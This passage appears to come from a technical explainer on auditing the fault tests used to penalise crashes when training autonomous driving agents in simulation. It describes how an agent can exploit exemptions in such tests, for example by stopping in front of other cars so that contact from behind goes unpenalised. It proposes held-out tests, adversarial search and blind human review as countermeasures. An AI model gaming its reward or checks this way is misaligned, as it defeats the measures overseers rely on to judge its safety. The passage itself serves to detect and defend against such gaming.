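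A developer can also grade the finished agent with a second fault test not used in training. The test used by Distelzweig and colleagues counts every contact with a pedestrian or cyclist as the agent's fault, so it would catch the side-on grazes that NAVSIM doesn't count. But it shares NAVSIM's exemptions for stopped cars and for contact from behind with other vehicles, so an agent that exploits those would pass both. A better second test would use evidence from before the contact. The developer also has to keep the second test's results out of the reward, or the agent can learn to exploit it too.

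A developer could use adversarial search to look for loopholes in a fault test. Xiao and colleagues replay each crash with the other car's path unchanged and a model of a careful driver in place of the tested car. The developer could keep the crashes that the fault test excuses but the careful driver would have avoided. Checking whether a crash was avoidable matters because the careful driver could have avoided only 7% to 45% of the crashes produced by three other search methods. Xiao and colleagues use one adversarial vehicle at a time and do not include pedestrians.

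Searching over other drivers' behaviour may still miss a loophole that the current agent has not discovered. A developer could look for such loopholes by training a copy of the agent in simulation and rewarding it for every crash that carries no fault penalty. Under NAVSIM's test, the copy would probably soon learn to stop in front of other cars.

People should also label the trained agent's own crashes, without knowing which reward produced them. The excused crashes need the most attention, because a wrong verdict there helps the agent. If reviewers check 100 randomly chosen excused crashes and find no mistakes, the true error rate could plausibly be as high as 3%. With 300 crashes, the figure is about 1%. The developer would need to repeat the review after each round of training, because correcting one loophole may lead the agent to another. AED did something similar for adversarial cars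 by training a second reward on the first one's failures. Nobody seems to have published such an audit of a driving agent trained with a fault-weighted penalty.
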